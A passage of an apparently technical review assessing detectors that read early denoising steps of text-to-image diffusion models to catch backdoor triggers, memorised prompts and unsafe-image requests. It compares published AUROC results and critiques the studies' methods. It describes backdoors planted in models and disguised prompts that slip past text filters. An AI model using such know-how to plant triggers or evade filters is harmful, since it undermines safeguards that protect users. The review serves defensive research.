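SET's accuracy on IBA was only 64.9 per cent, despite its high AUROC. It usually ranked triggered prompts above clean ones, but the radius it had learned from clean prompts was a poor threshold for separating them.

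### Why the peak at five steps is suspicious

Li, Li and colleagues tested other choices of denoising step while keeping the rest of SET unchanged:

| Step setting | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.3 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 42.0 | 57.2% |
| 5 (default) | 95.1 | 84.8% |
| 7 | 68.3 | 71.6% |
| 9 | 30.8 | 49.5% |

An AUROC of 14.3 means that in about 86 of 100 random pairs, the clean prompt scored as more suspicious than the triggered one. As with BadAct on BadT2I, reversing the scores would help only a defender who already knew the ranking was backwards.

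The default values match SET's averages over the five backdoors, so the other values are probably averages too. Five scores that average 14.3 add up to 71.5, so at most one can be above 50. The ranking at setting 1 was therefore backwards or uninformative for at least four of the five backdoors.

Li, Li and colleagues attribute the peak to unstable features in the earliest steps and a difference that fades later. That could explain a gentle rise and fall, but not a ranking that is mostly backwards at a setting of 1, nearly perfect at 5 and backwards again at 9. The paper also doesn't make clear whether 7 means the first seven steps or only the seventh. If it means the first seven, SET had all the information from the default setting plus two more steps, yet lost 27 points.

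Changes that have nothing to do with timing were just as disruptive:

| Clean prompts used for training | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| 600 | 37.8 |
| 800 | 61.8 |
| 1,000 (default) | 95.1 |
| 1,200 | 44.5 |
| 1,500 | 70.1 |

The researchers suggest that extra clean prompts make the clean region too large, but this can't explain why 1,500 prompts worked better than 1,200. The 18 alternative configurations also varied the layers and scaling factors. The best of them reached an AUROC of 77.6, and ten scored below 50.

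Such an isolated peak suggests that training the small network is unstable, that the settings suit these backdoors, or both. Repeating each configuration with several random seeds would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only one value for each. SET's ablation is therefore poor evidence that the fifth step is special, and its 95.1 may not hold for a backdoor that wasn't used to choose the settings.

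### The same detector, different scores

Three groups tested NaviT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with MS-COCO captions. Where a cell contains two values, they are for the one-token and sentence triggers of BadT2I, or the one-token and two-token triggers of VillanDiffusion.

| Backdoor | Zhai and colleagues | Wang, Gu and colleagues | Li, Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadT2I | 97.0, 89.7 | 95.4, 85.8 | 99.9 |
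| VillanDiffusion | 98.9, 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| EvilEdit | 85.5 | 74.8 | 70.8 |
| Personalisation | 99.8 | 65.8 | – |

The groups' results agree closely on BadT2I and VillanDiffusion, so a general error in running NaviT2I is unlikely. Failed triggers could explain much of the gap for EvilEdit, because Zhai and colleagues removed them and neither of the other papers mentions doing so. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' repair experiments, EvilEdit activated for only 46.8 per cent of triggered prompts.

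AUROC is an average over triggered prompts, so the size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose NaviT2I scores 85.5 on triggers that work and 50 on those that fail. The combined score is

0.468 × 85.5 + 0.532 × 50 = 66.6

This is below the 74.8 that Wang, Gu and colleagues measured, so failed triggers are more than enough to account for the difference. Some failed triggers probably still affect the network without changing the object in the picture. The prompts also differed. Zhai and colleagues compared captions about cats with other captions about cats, whereas Wang, Gu and colleagues used a trigger about dogs and clean captions that didn't mention dogs.

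Failed triggers can't explain the gap for personalisation. That backdoor worked for 92.9 per cent of prompts in Wang, Gu and colleagues' model, so the same calculation lowers 99.8 only to 96.3. The two groups gave the same name to quite different backdoors. In Zhai and colleagues' version, the phrase "* car" produced a chow chow, which is a drastic change of subject. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' version, a made-up token named after a dog toy replaced an ordinary dog with a particular toy dog, which is close to what the trigger's wording suggests.

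The disagreements are even larger for other detectors, as a comparison of the DAA and SET papers shows:

| Detector and backdoor | AUROC in Wang, Zhang and colleagues | AUROC in Li, Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAA-S on BadT2I | 61.3 | 97.3 |
| DAA-S on IBA | 97.5 | 78.3 |
| T2IShield, FTT, on IBA | 94.1 | 40.9 |
| T2IShield, CDA, on IBA | 81.5 | 5.5 |
| UFID on Rickrolling | 98.3 | 37.4 |

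The BadT2I results again differ because the backdoors differ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used versions that swap one object for another, such as a motorbike for a bicycle, while Li, Li and colleagues used one that isn't tied to any subject.

The choice of clean prompts could matter a great deal for IBA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues derived each clean prompt from a triggered one, so the two had similar content. Li, Li and colleagues don't describe how they chose their clean prompts. If they used ordinary captions, the triggered and clean prompts would differ in grammar and perhaps in length, and a detector could separate them by those differences even if the model had no backdoor. Running the same prompts through an unmodified model would show how much of the score comes from the backdoor.

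Prompt length can also affect detection. With Rickrolling, both versions of DAA improved as prompts got longer and were nearly perfect above 60 tokens. This may be relevant to NaviT2I's unusually high score of 95.5 on EvilEdit in Li, Liu and colleagues' test, which used prompts from real users instead of short captions. However, nobody has checked whether length affects NaviT2I in the same way.

### Which backdoors leave early traces?

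Backdoors that replace the whole image are easy to detect at step 1 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and so is BadT2I's patch. Detection is less consistent for object swaps. NaviT2I scored 99.8 when the backdoor replaced a car with a dog, 70.8 to 85.5 when it replaced a cat with a zebra in tests on MS-COCO captions, and 65.8 when it replaced a dog with a toy dog. The score fell as the original and the replacement became more alike.

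This may be because, at high noise, an ideal network's estimate is close to the average of all the images that fit the prompt. A dog and a toy dog look much the same when averaged over many poses and backgrounds, so a trigger that swaps them should change the first prediction very little. A car and a dog should differ more. A patch that is identical in every triggered image is unchanged by averaging, which would explain why BadT2I is easy to detect even though it changes only a small part of the picture.

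These comparisons also differ in how the backdoor was planted, so similarity may not be the cause. A better test would use the same method to plant several backdoors, with replacements that range from very similar to very different, and measure detection at each step.

Whether the first step misses a trigger also depends on where the backdoor is. A backdoor in the text encoder changes the U-Net's input from the start, even if its visible effect comes late. For example, NaviT2I detected Rickrolling's style backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an AUROC of 99.8, although the later steps mostly determine style. A backdoor in the denoising network could in principle leave the early steps unchanged.

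Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this possibility with BadT2I. The backdoor never worked when they trained it only at timesteps below 400, roughly the last 20 of 50 steps. When they trained it only at higher timesteps, it always worked, and TNC-Detect's accuracy was 93 to 94 per cent. This is good evidence that the patch backdoor needs the noisier part of sampling. The test doesn't cover backdoors that change only texture or fine detail, which the late steps can still alter.

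## Can early steps reveal a prompt that reproduces a training image?

Even a model that nobody has tampered with can reproduce a training image. Researchers call this memorisation, and it mostly affects images that appeared many times in the training data. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, once banned prompts containing "Afghan" because they produced copies of a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. Wen and colleagues point out that the ban did not stop the model from recreating the photograph.

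A memorised prompt keeps giving the same picture when the starting noise changes, while an ordinary prompt gives a different one each time. Wen and colleagues therefore expected memorised prompts to have a large text-conditional noise difference from the first step. Their measure is the average length of this difference.

### One step and one image

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1 with 50 DDIM steps. The 500 memorised prompts came from a list that Ryan Webster published in 2023. The 2,000 ordinary prompts were random strings or came from MS-COCO, the LAION training collection or a gallery of user prompts. The fourth column gives the share of memorised prompts caught when the threshold wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary prompts.

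| Starting noises per prompt | Steps used | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First | 96.0 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | First 10 | 98.9 | 94.4% | 1.9 |
| 1 | All 50 | 98.9 | 93.4% | 9.6 |
| 4 | First | 99.0 | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| 4 | First 10 | 99.8 | 98.2% | 7.5 |

Steps 11 to 50 did not improve detection. Running four starting noises for one step each worked nearly as well as running one for ten steps, and took less than half the time. An older method, which generates 16 complete images and checks how alike they are, took about 40 seconds and scored 93.4.

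### Why a copy shows at step 1

At step 1, an ideal network's estimate for "a blue bird" is a blurred average of many pictures, fairly close to the average of all images. If a prompt fits only one training image, the estimate is that image. A single image is usually much further from the overall average, so the noise difference is larger.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, developed this into a fuller account. They start from the fact that the squared error of the clean-image estimate is σ² times the squared error of the predicted noise. If L is the average training loss on noisy versions of one image with its prompt, the chance that the estimate lies within a distance r of that image is at least

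1 − σ² · L / r²

At step 1 of the 50-step DDIM run, σ² is about 169, so the bound is useful only if the network predicts the noise for that image almost perfectly.

The bound applies to noisy versions of the training image, whereas generation starts from pure noise. Kim and colleagues add a correction for this difference. The correction vanishes if the noise schedule ends in pure noise, but Stable Diffusion's schedule doesn't. If its latent values have a typical size of about 1, the correction is more than 4, so the corrected bound can't usefully limit a probability, which is never above 1.

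The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Kim and colleagues generated 20 images for each of 446 prompts on Webster's list, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 DDIM steps and a guidance weight of 7.5. For prompts that produced a copy, the first estimate made with the prompt was already closer to the training image than for the other prompts. The estimate made without the prompt stayed near the average image. Kim and colleagues found similar results with the DDPM sampler, on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on Realistic Vision, a model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

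Guidance then exaggerates the copy. If the estimate with the prompt is the training image x* and the estimate without it is the average image μ, the guided estimate is

μ + w · (x* − μ)

Suppose one value in the latent is 0 in the average image and 0.4 in the training image. With w = 7.5, the guided estimate is 3.0. This moves the latent strongly towards the training image, and both predictions at the next step use that latent. The prediction without the prompt therefore also starts to approach the training image.

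The measured gap between the two clean-image estimates peaked early and then shrank. A small gap late in the run can mean that both estimates already show the copied training image, which is another reason to measure early.

This also explains a remedy proposed by Jain and colleagues (2025), which is to start generation without the prompt and turn guidance on later. That removes the early push towards the training image, but it also removes the prompt from the steps in which it normally settles the subject. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies, and its example images for this one strayed too far from the prompt.

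### Sharper measures, small gains

Jeon, Kim and No (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, explain the noise difference in terms of sharpness. A model that has memorised an image gives it a narrow peak of probability, while an ordinary prompt allows a broad range of images. For Gaussian distributions with the same average, the expected squared score difference (the noise difference divided by the noise's weight) is

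Σ (λᵢ − λᵢ′)² / λᵢ′

where λᵢ is the sharpness in direction i without the prompt, meaning one divided by the variance, and λᵢ′ is the sharpness with it.

At step 1, noise hides most of the difference in sharpness, so Jeon and colleagues multiply by that difference once more before squaring, which raises its power from 2 to 4. If an ordinary prompt increases the sharpness from 1 to 1.1 and a memorised prompt increases it to 1.5, the original measure is 18 times as large for the memorised prompt, and the new measure is 458 times as large.

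The assumption of equal averages is doubtful here. In Kim and colleagues' account, the averages differ greatly at step 1, and that difference reveals the copy. Jeon and colleagues' general formula includes a term for this difference, but the simplified version omits it.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) argue that the length of the noise difference detects memorization well only at high and medium noise. At low noise, sharpness varies with direction, which the length alone may not show. They add a second term, the cosine similarity between the noise difference and the prediction without a prompt, calculated as if the noise level were close to zero.

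Their theorem gives a lower limit for this similarity, but it assumes that the two vectors are already nearly proportional, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also calculate both terms on pure noise while setting the network's noise-level input to almost zero. This combination never occurs in training, so the theory of low noise doesn't really cover it, although the calculation works in practice. The table uses one starting noise per prompt and no denoising beyond step 1.

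| Measure | SD 1.4, AUROC | SD 1.4, caught at 1% false alarms | SD 2.0, AUROC | SD 2.0, caught at 1% false alarms | Seconds for 10 prompts on SD 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise difference | 97.6 | 89.6% | 94.8 | 73.9% | 0.4 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 98.7 | 90.8% | 95.9 | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Asthana and Belagiannis | 99.4 | 93.5% | 95.3 | 79.1% | 1.1 |

A cross-attention measure did far worse at step 1, with an AUROC of 84.6 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

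The gains are smaller than the gap between two reported results for the original measure. On Stable Diffusion 1, with one step and one starting noise, Wen and colleagues detected 76.0 per cent of memorised prompts, while Jeon and colleagues detected 89.6 per cent with the same formula. The two groups used different ordinary prompts. Wen and colleagues included LAION captions that they assumed the model had not memorised, and a few high scores among these captions would be enough to raise the threshold.

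Huang and colleagues measure how far the latent moves at each step and compare this with its usual movement for 50 ordinary prompts. Over the first three steps, with one starting noise, this method gave an AUROC of 98.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same score as the noise difference gave. This is expected because guidance turns a large noise difference into a large movement. Their explanation, that the noise predicted with a memorised prompt is many times larger than the noise predicted without it, can't hold at step 1 because both predictions are then close to the starting noise. That noise has a length of about 128, and the two predictions differ by far less than that in these experiments.

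### What counts as a memorised prompt?

Nearly all of these scores depend on Webster's list. Wen and colleagues describe all 500 of its prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 as producing close copies, meaning images that score above 0.7 on SSCD, which uses a neural network to measure whether one image copies another. Using the same cut-off, Kim and colleagues found that only 135 of 446 prompts reproduced their paired training image in any of 20 attempts.

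The other 311 are not all harmless. According to Webster's labels, 86 of the 500 prompts copy their paired image, 30 copy a different training image, and 229 copy a template, such as a product photograph in which only the colour or pattern changes. The original evaluation found no copy for the remaining 155.

Detectors get credit for flagging those 155 prompts, although some of those flags may be false alarms. *JaRS* (2026) evaluates the groups separately on Realistic Vision. Its detector and the four measures it was compared with all reached an AUROC of at least 99.5 on prompts with a confirmed template copy. Most of the overall gap between them came from 198 prompts that gave no confirmed copy in four attempts. So the noise difference is very good at finding prompts that produce copies, and much of the difference between newer detectors comes from prompts whose correct label is unclear.

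### When the model copies only part of an image

A template copy can repeat a background exactly and change everything else. The length of the noise difference is computed over the whole latent, so the parts that aren't copied dilute the signal. Suppose the difference is 1 at each of 100 locations for an ordinary prompt, which gives a length of 10, and 2 at each location for a full copy, which gives 20. If a prompt copies only a quarter of the image, the length is 13.2, much closer to the ordinary case. Measured within the copied quarter alone, the length would be 10 for the partial copy and 5 for the ordinary prompt, the same two-to-one ratio as for a full copy.

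Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*. They generated 16 images for each of 300 memorised prompts and labelled every image by hand, because a memorised prompt sometimes produces a new image.

| Steps used | Full copies, AUROC | Full copies caught at 1% false alarms | Partial copies, AUROC | Partial copies caught at 1% false alarms |
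| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 97.9 | 93.4% | 91.8 | 62.9% |
| First 10 | 100.0 | 100.0% | 98.9 | 95.3% |
| All 50 | 99.9 | 100.0% | 99.0 | 56.0% |

At this threshold, detection misses more than a third of partial copies after one step and about a twentieth after ten. Running all 50 steps made strict detection worse again, so the best time to stop is early, but after more than one step.

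Chen and colleagues located the copied region using attention to the end-of-sequence token at the last denoising step. This token normally gets almost no attention, but it gets a lot in a copied region. Weighting the noise difference by this attention map raised the share of partial copies caught from 62.9 to 73.1 per cent at step 1 and from 95.3 to 98.5 per cent over ten steps. However, the map exists only once the image is finished, so even the step-1 result requires a complete run. The gains show that early detection could improve if the copied region could be located sooner.

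### Which words are responsible?

Wen and colleagues also traced the signal to individual tokens, by averaging the response of the length ℓ to each token's vector eᵢ over the steps:

score of token i = (1/T) · Σ ‖∂ℓ/∂eᵢ‖

In the paper's examples, changing the two highest-scoring tokens mostly stopped the copying, while changing several low-scoring tokens did not, even when this removed an artist's name. Some of the decisive tokens were symbols or trivial words that a person would hardly suspect.

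Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, applied both scores to RadEdit, which generates chest X-rays. Its training data include MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with doctors' reports. In the reports, a row of underscores replaces names, dates and other identifying details. Dutt averaged each distinct report text's noise difference over all denoising steps and treated the top 1 per cent of texts as memorised. Texts containing the underscores stood out in this group, and the underscores had the highest token score.

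This would be an awkward result, since hospitals add the marker to protect patients. But Dutt did not compare the generated X-rays with the training images, so the top 1 per cent are only suspected of reproducing them. The marker also appears in 21,373 distinct texts, so it can't identify a particular X-ray on its own.

Dutt's attempt to remove the effect weakens the case further. The average distance between 50 X-rays generated from the same prompt was 0.38. Deleting the markers, or replacing them with random words or numbers, raised it only to 0.42–0.45. Dutt takes this as a sign that the memorisation is too deep to fix by editing prompts. It could equally mean that the markers weren't causing the similarity, or that chest X-rays for one description look alike. The distance for low-scoring prompts would help decide between these explanations, but Dutt doesn't report it.

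### Catching a copy is easier than preventing it

The noise difference can also be used to reduce copying. Wen and colleagues adjust the encoded prompt at step 1, for up to ten rounds, until the difference falls below a chosen value, then generate the image with the adjusted prompt. During training, they skip any example whose noise difference is too large, which lengthens training by about 10 per cent. They tested both methods on models fine-tuned on 200 images repeated 200 times each, mixed with 120,000 others. Both methods reduced copying, and they weakened the match between image and prompt less than adding random tokens did.

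The correction at generation time worked less well in Huang and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their examples, the run moved away from the training image at first but drifted back later. Jeon and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts the starting noise and leaves the prompt alone, also still produced many copies and took about 50 seconds per image instead of 1.7.

Huang and colleagues instead watch the whole run and rescale the latent whenever its size or movement becomes abnormal. None of the resulting images scored above 0.5 on SSCD, and the method added about 0.01 seconds per image. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) also acts during generation, changing the guidance formula to push away from the memorised prompt's prediction. A few early steps are enough to recognise a memorised prompt, but the model can still return to copying the training image for as long as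 it receives text that leads to it.

### Memorised prompts and backdoor triggers

A few words in a prompt can decide whether a model copies a training image or produces a backdoor's planted picture. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model kept copying when only the decisive tokens were left in the prompt. Wang and colleagues use the same property to find a backdoor trigger. They cut a suspicious prompt in half, generate an image from each half, keep the half that still produces the planted picture, and repeat.

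No published study appears to have tested one detector on both backdoors and memorised prompts. Li and colleagues recently tested NDDL, which follows the whole run, on five backdoors but no memorised prompts, and the memorisation studies above include no backdoored models.

The noise difference might well detect a backdoor that always produces the same picture, since that picture acts like a memorised image. It would probably miss EvilEdit, which turns a cat into a zebra. The average zebra picture is not obviously further from the average of all images than the average cat picture is, so the length of the noise difference could look normal. NaviT2I could miss a long caption memorised as a whole, because such a caption may not contain a single dominant word.

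## Can early steps reveal a prompt that leads to an unsafe image?

A model can produce a violent or pornographic picture simply by drawing what the prompt describes, without a hidden trigger or any copying from the training data. Companies usually guard against this with a prompt filter, which checks the text before generation starts, or an image filter, which checks the finished picture. Several research groups have built detectors that work while the image is still forming.

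### What the usual filters miss

A prompt filter checks only the words, and people can disguise a request so that it passes the filter but the model still draws it. Even an undisguised prompt can produce both safe and unsafe images. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten images for each of 7,640 prompts about unsafe scenes, changing only the starting noise. About 90 per cent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 54 per cent of the images were unsafe. A text filter classifies all ten images the same way, so it is often wrong about some of them.

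*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on Z-Image-Turbo, a fast diffusion transformer. Its baseline, a conventional prompt filter, caught 97.6 per cent of the requests that led to an unsafe image, but it also flagged 39.1 per cent of those that led to a safe one. Many of these false positives were risky prompts that happened to produce a harmless image.

An image filter avoids this by checking the picture itself, but only after the model has run every denoising step. Image filters also make mistakes. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion agreed with human labels on 59.0 per cent of 400 generated images, and two other filters agreed on 73.5 and 89.2 per cent.

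### Classifying the predicted noise

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, introduced In-Generation Detection (IGD), which feeds all the values of the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50 into a small five-layer neural network. They trained it on 1,400 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts for unsafe images in seven categories such as violence and self-harm, and on 1,400 harmless MS-COCO captions. The training set contained no disguised prompts.

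IGD reached an AUROC of 95.5 on plain prompts and 98.1 on disguised ones, while the best of seven text filters scored 88.9 and 96.9. IGD's lead looks far larger in accuracy, at 91.0 per cent against 58.8 on plain prompts, but much of that gap comes from badly placed thresholds. A three-layer version of IGD had the same problem, with an AUROC of 96.5 and an accuracy of only 50.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues didn't test an image filter or measure running time, but stopping after step 5 would skip 45 of the 50 steps.

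It isn't clear that IGD recognises unsafe images. Its tests count every I2P prompt as unsafe, whatever image the model generates. Half the plain test prompts came from I2P, so IGD's 91 per cent accuracy means it flagged at least 82 per cent of the I2P prompts. When Liu and colleagues labelled the images that I2P prompts produced in their own tests, only 32 per cent were unsafe. IGD may partly be distinguishing the style of I2P prompts, which real users of image generators wrote, from the plain style of MS-COCO captions.

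Another possible problem is that Yang and colleagues don't say whether they used the same starting noise for every prompt. If they did, the prompts would be much easier to tell apart than in normal use, because the predicted noise at step 5 still consists mostly of the starting noise.

The effect of the step on plain prompts is also odd:

| Step read, of 50 | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of unsafe prompts |
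| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95.5 | 26.1% |
| 10 | 92.1 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 88.3 | 53.6% |
| 25 | 91.7 | 42.2% |
| 35 | 94.6 | 30.1% |
| 50 | 96.2 | 20.6% |

Yang and colleagues don't explain why the scores dip instead of rising throughout, as they would if the picture simply became easier to recognise as noise disappeared. Starting every run from the same noise could cause a dip, because the runs would at first differ only through their prompts, and later each would also contain the details of its own picture.

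### Using the model's own attention layers

Wukong, a detector by Liu and colleagues, reads image features inside the U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL. It runs the model normally until step 10, stops just before the last cross-attention layer, and uses that layer's weights to check for seven kinds of unsafe content.

Wukong swaps the usual roles of image and text in this layer. It encodes one word per category, such as "violence", and the layer's key matrix turns these words into queries Q. The layer's query matrix turns the image locations into keys K. The values V come from a new matrix, which Wukong learns together with a few further layers. The attention formula is the usual one, except that the softmax runs over image locations instead of tokens, so each category gets an average of the values weighted towards the locations that match its word best. Wukong then outputs one probability per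 category and stops the run if any exceeds 0.5.

The training data came from the 7,640 prompts described above, plus MS-COCO captions. A vision-language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the finished images, and people checked about a tenth of the labels. Because each label applies to an image rather than a prompt, Wukong can learn that the same prompt may produce a safe image from one starting noise and an unsafe image from another.

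| Test prompts | Wukong, AUROC | Best text filter, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out prompts from the same collection | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| I2P | 87.7 | 81.8 |
| CoPro, prompts written by a language model | 93.6 | 83.8 |
| Disguised, three collections | 83.4 to 91.8 | 57.9 to 65.1 |

Disguising prompts still weakens Wukong, though much less than it weakens the text filters. Replacing the attention calculation with a plain average lowered the AUROC on the held-out prompts from 95.5 to 86.5. So attention helps, but the test doesn't show that the model's own weights are better than newly trained ones.

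Liu and colleagues describe Wukong as about as accurate as image filters, but they left image filters out of the accuracy comparison. The closest substitute is Wukong's agreement with the labels, which came from finished images and which it matched on 94.5 per cent of the held-out prompts.

Wukong takes about 1.9 seconds to return a result, while Liu and colleagues report that generating and checking a full image takes more than 10. Their timings for the separate parts imply that a 50-step run without the image filter takes about 7.9 seconds, so Wukong takes about 76 per cent less time than that run. AUROC was already above 70 at step 1, then rose as expected and peaked within the first 10 steps.

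### One detector for several models

Wukong depends on one model's internal features, so a company offering several models would have to train and maintain a detector for each. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead converts every model's latents into small images and passes them all to one classifier.

Stable Diffusion's normal decoder would be slow for this, so FlowGuard uses a linear map:

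x̂ = W · z + b

Each colour value in the 128 × 128 preview is a weighted sum of latent values, with weights W, plus a constant b. FlowGuard fits W and b separately for each model, to match the output of the model's full decoder as closely as possible. The fitting needs no safety labels, and 100 examples were enough for recognisable previews. FlowGuard then removes the high frequencies, where noise obscures the image for longest, and passes the result to a vision transformer.

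The classifier's training data came from about 23,000 runs of five models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3, PixArt and two versions of FLUX. A vision-language model labelled the finished images for training, and people labelled the test images. Training began with nearly clean previews and moved in four stages to noisier ones, ending with previews from steps 20 to 30 of 50.

At step 20, FlowGuard's F1 was between 86 and 90 per cent on the five models used to train it. On models not used in training, it was 88 per cent for Qwen-Image and 87 per cent for Z-Image, but only 74 per cent for both Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe images from the last two. The same detector can therefore work on a new model, but the operator would need to test it on that model first.

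Yang and colleagues report that FlowGuard beat existing detectors, an image filter and two vision-language models, by more than 30 per cent in F1 on the same noisy previews. The image filter flagged every preview as unsafe, which shows that ordinary image filters can't simply be moved to an earlier step. The test doesn't show how FlowGuard compares with these filters on finished images. The researchers also didn't compare it with text filters, IGD or Wukong, or test disguised prompts separately. FlowGuard never reads the text, so disguising a prompt shouldn't affect it much if the picture looks the same.

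Stopping at step 20 skips 60 per cent of the steps. The paper's headline time saving, from 8.1 seconds to 0.2, comes from making a preview with the linear map instead of the full decoder. This makes the check faster but doesn't shorten normal generation, which decodes only once, at the end.

FlowGuard's performance depends most clearly on the step. Its F1 rose from 75 per cent at the earliest steps tested to 95 per cent at the end. One reason is that it decodes the noisy latent, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the noise level σ is still about 2.3 at step 20. The classifier in *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the encoded prompt as well as the latent.

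### Subtracting the noise

A newer detector, CSTI, removes much of this noise by subtraction. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) record the output of one layer in the middle of the network with the prompt and with an empty prompt, two passes that guidance already runs. Both passes use the same latent, so subtracting one output from the other cancels much of what the latent contributes.

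For each channel, CSTI records the average difference over all image locations and the root mean square, which measures size regardless of sign. If the differences at two locations are 2 and −2, the average is 0 and the root mean square is 2. If both differences are 2, the average and the root mean square are both 2. Together, the two numbers distinguish a change in one direction from changes that cancel out. Wen and colleagues' measure for memorised prompts also compares the two passes, but it keeps only the total length of the difference, so unlike CSTI it doesn't show which channels change.

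Li and colleagues' method collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, then uses a linear classifier to make one decision from them. For each model, they trained one classifier for nudity and another for violence, each on only 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones, none of them disguised.

They also ran IGD and Wukong on the same prompts, many of which were disguised. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts caught, averaged over the two concepts, when 5 per cent of harmless prompts set off a false alarm.

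| Model | Best text filter | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.3 | 90.8 | 84.2 | 94.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40.3 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 94.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 42.0 | 83.8 | 80.0 | 94.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 42.8 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 92.4 |
| Z-Image | 41.2 | 79.8 | 76.2 | 95.8 |

All three detectors perform far better than the text filters, so the advantage of inspecting the denoising process doesn't depend on a single group's method. The size of CSTI's lead is less certain because its developers ran the comparison, and because Wukong was designed for U-Nets, not for the transformers in the last two rows.

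The labels may also favour CSTI, which is designed to stop risky prompts whether or not they would produce an unsafe image. Wang and colleagues found that prompts from MMA-Diffusion, one of the disguised collections, produced a pornographic image only 11 per cent of the time on Z-Image-Turbo. CSTI flagged 93 per cent of that collection on the full Z-Image. The two models aren't identical, but a gap this large suggests that CSTI responds more to the prompt's content than to what the picture will show. Wukong was trained on images, so letting through a prompt that fails to produce an unsafe image may be correct by that standard but still count as a miss here.

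CSTI cut the time for a stopped run by 61 to 72 per cent. Li and colleagues did not compare CSTI with an image filter.

### How close can an early check come to an image filter?

Unlike the other studies, InGuard directly compares classifiers trained on finished images with classifiers of the same type trained on the diffusion model's estimate of the clean latent about halfway through denoising. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for five recent models that use 9 to 20 steps. They trained the classifiers to detect pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters, and Qwen3.7-Plus, a vision-language model, supplied the labels.

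The halfway check had an average F1 0.3 to 1.7 points below the image filter's. On Z-Image-Turbo, it scored 92.9 after 4 of 9 steps, against 93.1 for the finished image. Stopping generation at the halfway check skips 50 to 56 per cent of the steps, depending on the model. This is good evidence that an operator loses little accuracy by checking halfway, at least for these three kinds of content. The evidence is weaker for disguised prompts, which Wang and colleagues did not test separately with this detector.

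The clean estimate probably explains much of the difference from FlowGuard. The estimate is blurred, but the network has already subtracted the noise it predicts. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses this estimate, but during training, where a small network scores it to avoid decoding an image for every check.

### When should the check happen?

An early stop saves more steps, but the picture contains less to recognise. CSTI's results allow a rough calculation, because Li and colleagues tested steps 5 and 15 alone as well as all three steps together. For every 100 unsafe requests, with false alarms held at 5 per cent:

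| Steps read | Requests caught | Requests missed | Denoising steps skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 86.8 | 13.2 | 3,906 |
| 15 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 3,227 |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 94.5 | 5.5 | 3,308 |

Checking at step 5 saves the most computing, even though it misses more than twice as many unsafe requests as the combined check. The reason to wait for the combined check is therefore to catch more of those requests.

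Waiting also reduced false alarms when the researchers set the threshold in advance using a separate group of harmless prompts. Step 5 alone wrongly flagged 15.9 per cent of harmless test prompts, step 15 alone flagged 10.4 per cent, and the three steps together flagged 4.2 per cent. The method should keep the rate at or below 7.5 per cent if the two groups of harmless prompts are alike. Both single-step rates exceeded that limit, so the groups probably differed, as they would in real use.

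An operator could also check at several steps and stop at the first alarm, which FlowGuard's procedure allows. This would stop obvious cases sooner, but each check adds another chance of rejecting a harmless request. If three checks each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless requests, together they flag between 5 and 15 per cent, depending on how much their errors overlap. CSTI avoids this build-up of errors by combining the evidence before it decides.

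Small details are harder to catch early because fine structure settles late. A small wound or symbol could appear after a run has passed an early check. None of these studies breaks down its results by the size of the unsafe content. An operator who cares about such cases would still need an image filter for the requests that pass.

### Why these detectors wouldn't find most backdoors

IGD, Wukong, FlowGuard and CSTI all learn from examples what unsafe content looks like. NaviT2I needs no such examples, because it looks for a word with abnormal influence, whatever that word makes the model draw. It can therefore detect a trigger that turns a cat into a zebra, which a detector of unsafe content would not be expected to flag because the picture is harmless. However, NaviT2I may find no outlier when someone openly asks for a violent scene, since several ordinary words may share the influence.

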